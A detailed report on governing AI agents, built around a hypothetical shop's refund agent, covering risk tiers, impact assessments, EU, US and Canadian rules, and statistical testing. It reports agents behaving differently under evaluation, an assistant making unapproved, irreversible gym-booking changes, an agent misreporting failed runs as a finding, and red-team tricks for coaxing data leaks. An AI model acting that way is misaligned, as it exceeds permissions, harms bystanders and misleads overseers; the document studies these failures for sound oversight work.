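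| **3: high severity, hard to reverse** | 10% | Releases to live systems, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing | People do the work |

Dayos may automate some Tier 3 actions later, if safeguards such as real-time detection of unusual behaviour prove themselves in practice.

The scheme is clear and easy to copy, but its reversibility scores look optimistic. Dayos treats every Tier 1 action as reversible, meaning that staff can correct errors without lasting damage. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, staff can change the password again, but they cannot undo what the impostor has already read. Asking the user to confirm the reset would not help, because the impostor would be the one confirming it.

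Sorting the tickets also creates risk, because the agent judges each ticket's urgency and complexity and could mistake a change to permissions for an ordinary access request. The six agencies advise that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. Dayos could follow this advice by blocking the agent's access to the tools that Tier 3 work requires. Its case study reports how much money the agent saved but not how often it was wrong, so the study is weak evidence that Dayos set the tiers correctly.

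MSD, the pharmaceutical company, grades whole agents instead of individual tasks. It has five levels of agency, based on factors such as what an agent may do, how closely people oversee it, and how much data and context it can use. The level determines the review:

- Agents at the lower levels go through a quick, lightweight review.
- Agents at the middle levels go through the company's established AI impact assessment.
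- Agents at the higher levels go to enterprise architecture review, which looks at how a system fits with the company's other systems, and to testing where appropriate.
- For the highest levels, MSD also requires technical measures beyond monitoring. It is building software that enforces its policies while agents run, at the gateway their requests pass through, and will have this in place before it enables higher levels of autonomy.

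Dayos's tiers limit what an agent does with each ticket, while MSD's levels determine how much scrutiny an agent gets before anyone can use it. A company could use both. MSD's approach is practical for a company of its size, since fully reviewing every small assistant would take too long. But an agent with little power to act can still do serious harm if people trust its output. For example, MSD uses agents to help produce clinical trial protocols, where an error could be serious even if the agent only wrote a draft.

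The refund agent does not fit neatly into Dayos's tiers because a $40 refund is low in severity but hard to reverse. Human review of every case is possible but would take more than eight full-time staff, since 2,000 requests a day at two minutes each come to about 67 hours. The shop could reasonably let the agent pay small refunds without human review because the payment tool limits the damage, but it should not justify this by calling the payments reversible.

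### Should agents do only low-risk work?

Dayos lets its agent work on moderately serious problems as long as an engineer approves the fix. The six agencies' guidance of May 2026 is stricter, and recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security kept this restriction in its own edition, which it last modified in September. The agencies' argument runs roughly as follows:

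1. Current tests capture real operating conditions only in part, and agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them.
2. So an organisation cannot reliably establish that an agent and its safeguards will hold up in operation.
3. If they fail on a sensitive or important task, the damage may be severe and hard to undo.
4. Until security practices, tests and standards mature, organisations should therefore give agents only tasks where a failure would do little harm.

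The second step is the most vulnerable, because limits outside the model, such as the $100 check in the payment tool, do not depend on how the agent behaves, so the shop can limit the harm from an agent whose behaviour it cannot predict.

A simple ceiling works better for money than for data. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) notes that access controls rarely account for what the agent did earlier. An agent with permission to read a customer's record and to send email could leak the record by doing one after the other, and a simple ceiling would not prevent that.

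Refusing to use an agent also carries risk. Kaplan and Garrick argued about nuclear reactors that any proposed alternative needs its own risk analysis, which will also be incomplete. The shop's clerks, for example, see the same addresses as the agent and also make mistakes.

Supporters of tiering hold that risk depends on the particular action, that stronger controls can make a more serious action tolerable, and that experience can show when to loosen those controls. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term "graduated autonomy" for relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability, rather than granting autonomy by default.

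However, a good record is weak evidence about rare and expensive failures. If the shop runs the agent for 100 days without a major fault, the true rate could still be as high as 3% a day, or about one fault every 33 days, at the 95% confidence level. The record also covers only the permissions the agent had at the time, and an agent that can pay $1,000 is a more attractive target than one that can pay $100. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that effective oversight can cost enough to undermine the reason for using an agent. If the tiers depend on human checks, managers therefore have a motive to relax those checks too early.

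The two sides are closer than they first appear, because the six agencies also recommend graduated autonomy and human approval before high-impact actions. The agencies set no threshold for "low-risk". Paté-Cornell, writing for the Hoover Institution in 2025, contrasts adjectives of this kind with a numerical distribution of outcomes. A capped refund might qualify as low-risk if the term describes the risk after controls, but probably would not if it describes the task before any controls.

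A deployer can learn little from the low-risk label, as a recent case shows. Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the low-risk advice on 11 August, a day after ABC News reported that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in a gym-booking system. The assistant reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not reverse. Booking a gym class is a low-risk task, but the harm came from what the assistant was able to change, and it affected someone who had not asked for its help.

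The case for tiering is stronger for capped payments, because the shop can test the cap directly, but the agencies have the better argument about sensitive data, because a leak can't be reversed and its harm has no natural limit. The shop can act on both conclusions by giving the agent order numbers, items and dates, and keeping names, addresses and card details inside the payment tool.

### When the likelihoods are guesses

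The figure of one day in 100 for the refund fault is a guess, because a new agent has no history to base it on. A manager who wants to launch the agent can therefore choose a smaller number and make the risk look lower.

Kaplan and Garrick reply that a probability expresses a state of knowledge, while a frequency is the result of repeated trials. They argue that without enough data, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". They are right that leaving out the number does not remove the uncertainty, but the shop's number may still be poor, so the shop should record its reasons for the number and avoid relying on it too heavily.

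One way to do that is to use a range. Suppose the fault could occur as rarely as one day in 1,000 or as often as one day in 20. If it runs for a full day each time, its average cost is between $80 and $4,000 a day, and the decision to launch may depend on which likelihood the shop assumes. If somebody always finds it within an hour, the range is about $3 to $167 a day. Even $167 is well below the $800 cost of routine errors, so the shop no longer needs to know the likelihood precisely.

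Another method is to consider only the worst case, regardless of its likelihood. The deployment plan's maximum payout of $200,000 a day would total $600,000 over a three-day weekend. The owners can judge whether the business would survive that without knowing how probable it is. On its own, though, this method can rule out almost anything, because people can nearly always imagine a worse case.

It is more useful alongside a limit on total loss. *AGL-1* (2026), a paper on governing AI in companies, includes budget and transaction limits among its controls for agents, along with ways to interrupt agents and reverse their actions. If the shop's payment tool stops at $90,000 a day and stays off until a person restarts it, a faulty agent can pay out no more than that before someone has to look.

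The payment limit would not stop an agent that refunded every request, because at the average of $40 those refunds would total $80,000, which is below the limit. To catch this fault, the shop would have to notice that the agent was approving an unusual share of requests. A payment limit also doesn't protect customers' addresses, so the shop would need a separate limit on how many records the agent can read.

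### Who accepts what is left

Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures. A named person accepts or refuses it. IMDA advises organisations to decide whether their residual risk is tolerable, and acknowledges that some risk will always remain. Kaplan and Garrick likewise hold that safeguards can make a risk as small as we like but never zero.

The shop might record its residual risk as routine errors of up to about $800 a day, a loss of about $3,300 from a fault that staff find within an hour, a loss of up to $90,000 if nobody notices the fault, and a small but unknown chance that the agent reveals details of an order. The statement should include the assumptions behind these figures, since the $3,300 figure, for example, is wrong for two days out of seven if the hourly check does not run at weekends.

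The six agencies advise organisations to define in their policies who owns the risk. That person should have the authority to accept the possible loss for the shop and to stop the launch. The engineer who built the agent may understand it best but usually lacks that authority, and the supplier cannot accept a loss on the shop's behalf. The shop might choose its chief operating officer.

The chief operating officer must be able to refuse the risk. If the officer thinks $90,000 is too much, the shop can change the plan. During the first release, 100 requests a day would lead to at most about $4,000 in refunds, so a daily limit of $5,000 would be enough. The officer could accept that risk now and consider the larger one before the next stage.

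The chief operating officer can accept the shop's financial losses, but when the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer bears the loss, and no one at the shop can accept it on the customer's behalf.

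## Assessing impact on people

Wrong refusals harm customers, so the shop needs a study that starts with them. An impact assessment is a study of how the agent affects people and groups, including those who never use it. The international guidance for this work is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC 42005, 2025). It covers organisations that use AI as well as those that build it. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it sets no requirements against which an auditor could certify an organisation.

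ISO/IEC's final draft describes the assessment as a formal, documented process. It defines an interested party as anyone who can affect a decision, is affected by it, or believes they are. The last group includes a customer who suspects that the agent refused her because of her English. Her suspicion gives the shop something to check, even if she turns out to be wrong.

### Four assessments that overlap

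| | Main question | What it might find in the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk assessment** | What could go wrong, how likely is it and how bad would it be? | A fault could cost the shop $80,000 in a day |
| **Impact assessment** | What does the agent do to people, both when it works and when it fails? | Some customers lose refunds they are owed and don't know how to object |
| **Data protection impact assessment** | Does this use of personal data endanger people's rights and freedoms? | The agent can read addresses it does not need |
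| **Bias audit** | Do results differ between groups? | One group's error rate is several times another's |

A risk assessment and an impact assessment differ mainly in whose losses they count. If all 20 of the agent's daily errors were wrong refusals, the shop's accounts would show a gain of $800 a day, while an impact assessment would record an $800 loss to customers. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires a company to consider individuals and societies in its risk assessment, and to take the impact assessment's results into account. But a company's risk assessment tends to start from the company's own objectives, and may not include customers' losses until customers complain or sue.

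An impact assessment also covers effects on people that are not failures. If the refund agent works perfectly, the shop may need fewer refund clerks, which is probably what the shop intended.

European data protection law requires a data protection impact assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. That assessment is broader than a security check and can overlap heavily with an impact assessment. But it starts from the data, and an agent can hold the right data securely and still refuse a refund it should have paid. A bias audit is narrower still, because an agent that wrongly refused 10% of customers in every group would pass it.

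### Working through the steps

The shop begins by writing down the agent's purpose. "Reduce the cost of refunds" and "settle refund requests correctly and quickly" could describe the same software, but under the first, a customer who gives up counts as a success. The shop should also write down how people might use the agent for other purposes. ISO/IEC's draft treats misuse as foreseeable if it results from readily predictable behaviour, such as staff sending warranty claims to the refund agent because it answers faster.

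The next step is to identify the people affected, and the published standard has separate headings for those directly affected and for other interested parties. Customers who ask for refunds and clerks whose work changes are directly affected. Someone who received the shoes as a gift may never speak to the agent, but cannot get a refund if the agent deals only with the person who placed the order. The gym member whom an AI assistant removed from a waiting list was in a similar position. The draft suggests that labour representatives, among others, can contribute to the assessment, and clerks probably already know about the gift problem.

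The shop then lists benefits and harms for each group. Benefits belong in the assessment because not using the agent also affects people, for example by making them wait three days for money they could have had in minutes. But the shop should not subtract one person's harm from another person's benefit, because correct decisions for 1,980 customers don't help the 20 who get incorrect ones.

For each harm, the shop estimates severity (how much one person loses and whether they can recover it) and reach (how many people it affects). These estimates are worth keeping separate, for the same reason Kaplan and Garrick kept probability separate from consequence. A one-minute delay for 2,000 people and a lost $400 coat for one person might get similar combined scores, but they call for different responses.

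Measures reduce a harm before it happens, and remedies repair it afterwards. For a wrong refusal, a measure might be a better instruction or a second check. A remedy would let the customer reach a person, have the decision corrected and receive the money owed. The shop needs both, since no measure will bring 20 errors a day down to zero.

A named person then signs the assessment or refuses to. Nobody at the shop can accept a loss on its customers' behalf, so the signature can only mean that the shop has taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm and will put right what remains. It would be unwise to leave the decision to a manager whose bonus depends on the savings. The assessment also needs a date for its next review. ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), a summary of the standard, recommends updating assessments from design through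 to operation.

ISO/IEC's draft allows an organisation to use a shorter assessment to decide whether an agent needs a full one, provided the organisation documents what counts as high-risk. Like MSD's levels of agency, this saves work, but it also gives a lot of power to whoever completes the shorter assessment.

### When the agent meets its limit and one group bears the errors

Suppose the shop checks the agent's decisions at full release and finds exactly 20 errors in 2,000, which meets R2's 1% limit. Then somebody separates the customers who write in a second language from the rest:

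| Customers | Requests a day | Error rate | Wrong decisions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing in a second language | 200 | 5.5% | 11 |
| Everyone else | 1,800 | 0.5% | 9 |
| **All** | **2,000** | **1.0%** | **20** |

A tenth of the customers experience more than half of the errors, at eleven times the rate of everyone else. If the errors are independent, a customer in this group has about a 43% chance of at least one wrong decision over ten refund requests, compared with about 5% for other customers. But the errors may well not be independent. If the agent misunderstands a particular way of describing damage, the same person could get a wrong decision every time.

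The shop first needs to know whom the errors harm. If the agent were overpaying these 11 people, the shop would bear the loss. Suppose instead that staff recheck the cases and find that the agent wrongly refused nearly all 11. It reads "the shoe is opened under" to mean that the customer has opened the parcel, when the customer means that the sole has come off.

Complaints are unlikely to reveal this. R3 sends disputes to staff, but a customer must first recognise that the decision was wrong and contest it in the language that caused the trouble. A random sample of all decisions isn't much better. A sample of 300 would include only about 30 from this group, and there is an 18% chance that none of those 30 would be wrong.

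The assessment should change several things, starting with the requirement:

- **R2** now reads: "Of the requests it decides, the agent must decide at most 1% wrongly, both overall and among customers who write in a second language." For that group, the limit is two errors a day instead of eleven.
- **Evidence for R2** now includes a separate sample from the group, large enough to estimate its error rate.
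- **The agent** asks a question when a description is unclear, and lets customers write in their own language if it handles that language better.
- **Until the agent meets the new limit,** staff check every refusal it proposes to this group. If it proposes to refuse 50 of the 200, at two minutes each, that takes about an hour and forty minutes a day.
- **The remedy** is to reopen past refusals. After 30 days at full release there would be about 330 wrong decisions, worth $13,200 at the average refund. The shop should contact these customers, because most of them will not write again.
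- **The deployment plan** makes the group's error rate a release criterion, so the agent cannot move to the next stage on its overall rate alone.

The new R2 caps the group's error rate. Requiring the two error rates to be equal would be worse, because the shop could comply by getting 5.5% of decisions wrong for everyone. That would be 110 errors a day, and a bias audit would find no difference between the groups.

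The shop should also find out how often its clerks wrongly decided these requests before it deployed the agent. If their error rate was 8%, withdrawing the agent would make the same customers worse off. That would be a reason to fix the agent rather than switch it off, but it would not excuse the agent's 5.5% error rate, which the shop now knows about and can reduce.

The shop could group customers in countless ways, such as by age, region, device or time of day, and if it checks enough small groups, one will look bad by chance. It should therefore choose groups in advance, where there is some reason to expect a difference. Language is an obvious choice for an agent that reads what people write, and ISO/IEC 42005 has a heading for the languages of the deployment environment.

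### The fundamental rights assessment in EU law

AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, from the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, requires certain deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. This applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity or road traffic, are exempt.

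The assessment has six parts:

1. The process in which the deployer will use the system.
2. How long and how often it will use the system.
3. The categories of people and groups likely to be affected.
4. The specific risks of harm to them, taking into account what the provider has disclosed.
5. How humans will oversee the system.
6. What the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint mechanisms.

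The deployer then sends the results to the national authority that supervises the market. In similar cases, the deployer can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. If it considers during use that any of the six parts is out of date, it must update the information. The Act separately requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended part of Article 27 in July 2026. It also moved the start date for the duties on high-risk systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, including the duties in Article 27, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028, but Article 27 does not cover them. A system already in use on the relevant date comes under the rules only if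 its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

A deployer may now reuse or refer to the relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment, and the EU's AI Office must provide a questionnaire template that allows for this. Reuse reduces duplicate work, but a deployer that copies from its data protection assessment may overlook harms that have little to do with data.

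The refund agent probably falls outside Article 27. Nannini and colleagues say that customer-service agents that process refunds are subject to the Act's transparency duties, and are high-risk only if they feed into credit or insurance decisions. If the shop began using refund histories to decide who may pay in instalments, the agent could become high-risk even if the refund tool stayed the same. Most of the transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains, and the amendment did not postpone them.

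An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, yet an ordinary private employer does not have to complete a fundamental rights assessment for it, because the employer is neither a public body nor a bank or insurer. A public university using the same agent would have to complete one. This difference is odd, because rejected applicants could suffer the same harm in both cases.

The amendment is more helpful on bias. It allows deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct serious bias and other data would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The provision does not require deployers to look for bias. The shop would not need this permission to find its second-language problem, since it can ask customers which language they prefer.

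### High-impact AI in the US government

The US has a comparable rule for federal agencies. In April 2025 the White House's budget office, OMB, issued memorandum M-25-21, which directs agencies to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI. ML Strategies, a government-relations firm, summarises the definition as AI whose output is the basis for decisions about matters such as civil rights, privacy, health and safety, or access to housing, credit and employment. The memorandum replaced several levels of risk with this single category, so an agency's obligations depend heavily on whether a use falls within it.

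For a high-impact use, an agency must test the system before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor for adverse effects, and train the people who operate it. It must also provide human oversight, offer remedies or appeals, and consult users and the public. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, a law firm's summary, adds that agencies had 365 days to document these practices. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement but must publish the waiver. If a system does not comply and has no waiver, the agency must safely stop using it.

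FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the 3 April 2026 deadline. Some had met the requirements, others were still working on them, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. Some agencies had reclassified uses, which exempts those uses from the requirements without an assessment or a waiver.

Reclassification can be correct, because an agency that listed everything as high-impact in its first inventory should revise the list. But the definition is loose enough for agencies to leave out important uses. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office thinks AI that helps evaluate applicants is likely to fall outside the high-impact category, which requires more scrutiny. That presumably depends on whether the tool is the "basis" for a decision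 or only helps someone make it. The EU, by contrast, classifies tools that screen applicants as high-risk.

Later reviews suggest that classification is still a weak point. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration, which supports small firms with loans and advice, found that the agency needed better classifications for high-impact uses. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency have not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards. This evidence shows that a binding deadline and a duty to switch systems off did not produce full compliance, but it does not show how good the completed assessments are.

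### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated system to make or support administrative decisions about people. Officials answer questions about the project, the data, the decision and its effects, and the safeguards they have planned. Their answers produce a score that places the system at one of four levels, from Level I (little or no impact) to Level IV (very high impact).

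The level determines what the department must do. At Levels I and II the system may decide without direct human involvement, while at Levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. Departments must also publish the results, so outsiders can compare the answers with what they know about the system.

A score makes assessments consistent and attaches consequences to the form that an official cannot easily ignore. But a small difference in the score can also change what is required. Level III begins just above 50% of the maximum impact score. If a department's planned safeguards earn at least 80% of the available points, the method deducts 15% from the system's impact score. A system that scores 55% would then fall to about 47%, which is Level II, and a person would no longer have to make the final decision.

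Many of the questions about safeguards concern whether a process exists, such as a documented process for testing data for bias. If the shop were a government department, it could truthfully answer yes and still have an agent that wrongly decides 5.5% of one group's requests. The questionnaire is more useful for deciding how much scrutiny a system needs than for finding out what the system does.

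### Do assessments go out of date?

One objection to all these forms is that they describe a system at a single moment, while an agent changes. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the EU's AI Act depends on unstated assumptions that people can define a system's boundary at deployment, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that each party's role is clear. The paper argues that these assumptions become "brittle" for agents that act and adapt on their own.

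The paper's best illustration is a vending machine. Anthropic, an AI company, had its model Claude run a small shop in its offices, where the agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked. A later version with better models and oversight tools did much better there, but when the same system ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. The result changed because the people around the agent were different. These losses were commercial and small, but an assessment of an agent's effects on people could likewise be right in one place and wrong in another.

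Defenders of the Act can point to its duty to update. Nannini and colleagues argue that the Act already addresses, in principle, the risks that agents amplify, because the legal consequences depend on where an agent works, what it does and whose rights it affects. They advise providers to keep a full inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A shop that kept one would notice when a new tool allowed its agent to affect new people.

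This answer works well for changes that somebody makes deliberately, but less well for changes that nobody notices. Article 27 requires an update when the deployer "considers" that something has changed, and the six parts it lists do not include the model's version. If a supplier replaces the model and second-language errors rise from 1% to 5.5%, the descriptions of the process, the people and the oversight could all still look accurate. Only a new measurement would show that the risks had changed. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

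### Do they become box-ticking?

The other objection is that an organisation assessing itself will do only what the form requires. The most detailed evidence comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which has applied to automated hiring tools since July 2023. The law requires bias audits rather than full impact assessments, and most of the tools are not agents. Employers covered by the law must have an independent auditor test the tool each year for differences by race and sex. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants.

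*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators looked for these documents at 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer without these documents is exempt or ignoring the rules. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024), based on interviews with 16 people who worked with the law, found that unclear definitions had left auditors, vendors and employers to decide in practice what the law meant.

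Official enforcement appears to have missed violations of the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for enforcing it. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

New York arguably shows what happens when organisations decide whether a rule applies to them and nobody checks. It doesn't show that the audits are useless, since most employers in the study had published none to judge. The American agencies that reclassified their uses raise the same problem. Canada requires departments to publish their results, which helps, but only for systems they have assessed. Regulators would probably gain more by requiring organisations to publish their reasons for treating a system as exempt than by lengthening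 the assessments.

No regulator asks for the shop's assessment, so the shop has to guard against box-ticking itself. A simple check is to compare the requirements, permissions and release criteria before and after the assessment. If nothing has changed, either the first design was unusually good or the assessment wasn't thorough. The second-language finding changed R2, and the shop now has to show that the agent meets the new version. At first release, only about ten requests a day will come from second-language customers. Even at a 5.5% error rate, that is roughly one error every two days, so the shop would learn very slowly from live requests alone.

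## Testing against the requirements and releasing in stages

Live requests provide evidence slowly, but the shop can also test the agent on copies of requests its clerks handle. The clerks receive about 200 second-language requests a day, so one month's copies would provide about 6,000 test cases from this group before the agent answers any customers.

To test R2, the shop compares the agent's decisions on these copies with new decisions by trained reviewers, because the clerks' original decisions include mistakes. Reviewers make mistakes too. If they get 1% of cases wrong, even a perfect agent will appear to make about ten errors in 1,000 cases, so a second reviewer should settle every case in which the agent and the first reviewer disagree.

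### What counts as evidence

IMDA suggests testing four things, which apply to the refund agent as follows:

| | Question | A test of the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Completed tasks** | Did the request end in the right result? | Staff decide the same request, and the shop compares the two answers and sums |
| **Compliance with procedure** | Did the agent follow the rules and involve a person when it should? | A customer writes "this can't be right" and never uses the word "dispute" |
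| **Correct tool use** | Did it call the right tools, in the right order, with the right inputs and permissions? | The log shows a check of the warehouse record before the payment request, and no look at anyone else's order |
| **Robustness** | What does it do when something goes wrong? | The order tool returns an error, or the order contains two identical pairs of shoes |

An agent can pass the first test and fail the others. Suppose it refunds $40 for a pair of returned shoes without checking whether they arrived. If they did arrive, the refund is correct, and a tester who reads only the final message will record a success. But the agent could also refund a customer who sent nothing back. IMDA therefore advises deployers to test the whole workflow, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls, not only its final output.

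Software can check most tool calls automatically. For example, it can check whether a payment request came after the warehouse check. A person or another language model has to judge whether the agent explained a refusal clearly. IMDA notes that companies now use models to evaluate agents, together with some human review. The human review matters because a judge model also makes mistakes. If it misses a fifth of the agent's errors, an agent that decides 1.2% of requests wrongly will appear to have an error rate of 0.96%, just inside the shop's limit.

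The test environment should also resemble the real one. IMDA asks deployers to weigh realism against the danger of giving an agent early access to tools that affect the real world. For the shop, a good compromise is a copy of the payment tool that enforces the same limits and returns the same messages but moves no money.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the agent decides 300 randomly chosen requests and gets them all right. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of this happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The shop can therefore put the error rate below 1% at the 95% confidence level. In general, if there are no failures in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate *p* solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives about 3/*n*. Supporting a limit of 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

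A clean run is a demanding test, though, and a good agent will often fail it. The shop can allow a few errors if it checks more decisions. Each row below gives the same 95% confidence that the true rate is under 1%:

| Errors allowed | Decisions to check | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 76% |
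| 2 | 628 | 39% | 87% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% | 98% |

The shop has plenty of old requests, so the last row is the most sensible choice. Checking 1,049 decisions from second-language customers and another 1,049 from everyone else would take about 70 hours at two minutes each. If the agent meets the 1% limit for both groups, it also meets it overall.

The shop has to choose its row before it sees any results. An agent whose true error rate is exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing any one of these tests, but if the team changes a few words in the prompt after each failure and tests again, the agent has about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts. Each new attempt also needs new cases, because engineers who have studied the old failures can fix those requests without improving the agent on others.

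Sampling is for behaviour that depends on the model. R1 needs only a few test payments, because the payment tool enforces it.

Testing complete tasks also takes fewer trials than testing each step, because errors build up from step to step. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step completes 20 steps without an error only about 82% of the time. To complete 99% of such tasks, it would need to be right about 99.95% of the time at each step, and by the 3/*n* rule a tester would need about 6,000 clean trials of each of the 20 steps to show this. By the same rule, 300 clean runs of the whole task support the 99% completion rate directly. Whole-task runs also take account of mistakes that the agent makes and then corrects.

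### When trials are not independent

All of this assumes that trials are independent, and an agent's trials often aren't. If an agent fails independently at random on a tenth of its attempts at any request, it succeeds eight times in a row only about 43% of the time. But an agent can also average 90% by always succeeding on nine requests in ten and always failing on the rest, perhaps because it misreads a phrase such as "opened under".

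A tester who runs each request once cannot tell these agents apart. Running each request eight times shows the difference, because the first agent will get all eight right on about 43% of requests and the second on 90%. The agents also need different remedies. Running a request twice and comparing the answers would expose many of the first agent's errors but none of the second's, because the second agent would give the same wrong answer both times.

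Repeating the same requests therefore cannot replace testing different ones. If the shop runs 30 requests ten times each without a failure, it has 300 successful trials. But if the agent fails consistently on certain kinds of request, those trials count as only 30, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 10% instead of 1%. Small changes to the inputs, which IMDA also recommends, add some variety. The shop might keep the facts of a request the same and change the spelling, the order of the sentences or the word for the damaged part.

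Some dependence on the choice of test requests is harder to remove. Old requests from one week in January, for example, include many about Christmas presents and few about sandals. The shop can also learn almost nothing about attackers from ordinary requests, so it has to test for attacks separately, using its threat model.

### Two tests of what an agent does with data

City Developments, a Singapore property company, has an internal agentic system that answers employees' questions about the business. The company worried mainly that employees might obtain figures from parts of the business they had no right to see. IMDA's case study describes how Knovel Engineering, an AI consultancy, tested for this with seven user accounts and four domains of data, which gives 28 pairings.

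The testers logged in to accounts with restricted access and gradually steered long conversations towards forbidden subjects. For example, an employee with access to property data might end up asking about one hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. The testers then compared the answers with those given to an authorised account, so they could recognise a leak even if the system did not present it as one. They also exploited the system's tendency to be helpful by giving it partly correct versions of its own instructions and tool calls, then checking whether it corrected the mistakes or filled in the gaps.

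The same trick would work well on the refund agent. A tester could log in as one customer, quote another customer's order number and write, "I think I had it sent to 14 Elm Street?" If the agent replies that the parcel went to number 41, it has revealed the other customer's address, even though the tester never asked for it.

The grid of accounts and domains ensures that the testers don't forget a combination, but it doesn't measure how often a boundary fails. If the model had to enforce the boundaries, one conversation without a leak per pairing would be weak evidence, and 300 per pairing would mean 8,400 conversations. Far fewer are enough if the database checks each user's rights before it returns anything. IMDA's account does not give the number of leaks Knovel found, so it is more useful as a test design to copy than as evidence about City Developments' system.

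According to *AI Agents*, an account from Singapore's cyber-security agency (CSA), Google and the Singapore government began a trial of computer-use agents in August 2025. The trial ran for about four months and produced findings. The partners tried three uses: checking government websites for faults, testing the safety of chatbots, and helping citizens apply for social assistance.

In the third use, the testers gave the agent information that an application required, along with unnecessary personal details. The agent included those details in what IMDA calls a significant number of cases. The testers logged its reasoning at each step and found that it sometimes considered the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to pass on everything it had received.

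A test of task completion might have missed this, because a complete and correct application can still give a government office details of an illness unrelated to the claim. IMDA suggests that the reasoning logs could help people write more specific instructions. Such instructions may reduce the problem, but it would be safer to use a form that accepts only the necessary fields, or to keep the other details from the agent.

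In the chatbot use, the agent read the screen through screenshots. It handled different languages and formats well but had trouble reproducing long responses accurately, which short test cases would not have revealed. IMDA reports these results without rates, so a deployer can learn from them which failures to look for but not how common they are.

### Why a benchmark score is not enough

A supplier may offer the shop a benchmark score in place of this work. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard grading method, used for comparing models. However, two models with similar scores can perform very differently on a particular organisation's tasks.

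Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and graded the results against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were nearly level at the top of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. But on Epoch's own tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

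Even the higher score would not justify handing over the work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains why in its account of an earlier round in October, when the two leading models both scored 65%. The score is the share of items on a grading list that the output satisfied, so a model can satisfy the easy items and miss the one that matters. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing, and it then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Every one of the outputs would have needed rejection or revision if an employee had submitted it.

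Hong and colleagues give several reasons for the gap between benchmark results and performance at work. Benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, they often compare new models with older ones rather than with people, and developers sometimes train models with a particular benchmark in mind. An overall index can also hide differences between skills. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch's index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, but that Claude Fable 5.1 leads on software engineering by 167 to 164.

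Model rankings depend on the work being tested, so Epoch's result does not mean that Fable 5.2 is the better model for refunds. The October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and planning research projects and designing graphs are not the main work of most organisations. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on a different set of 206 tasks in fields such as law, finance and chip design (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). The shop should use public scores to choose two or three models, then test those on refund requests.

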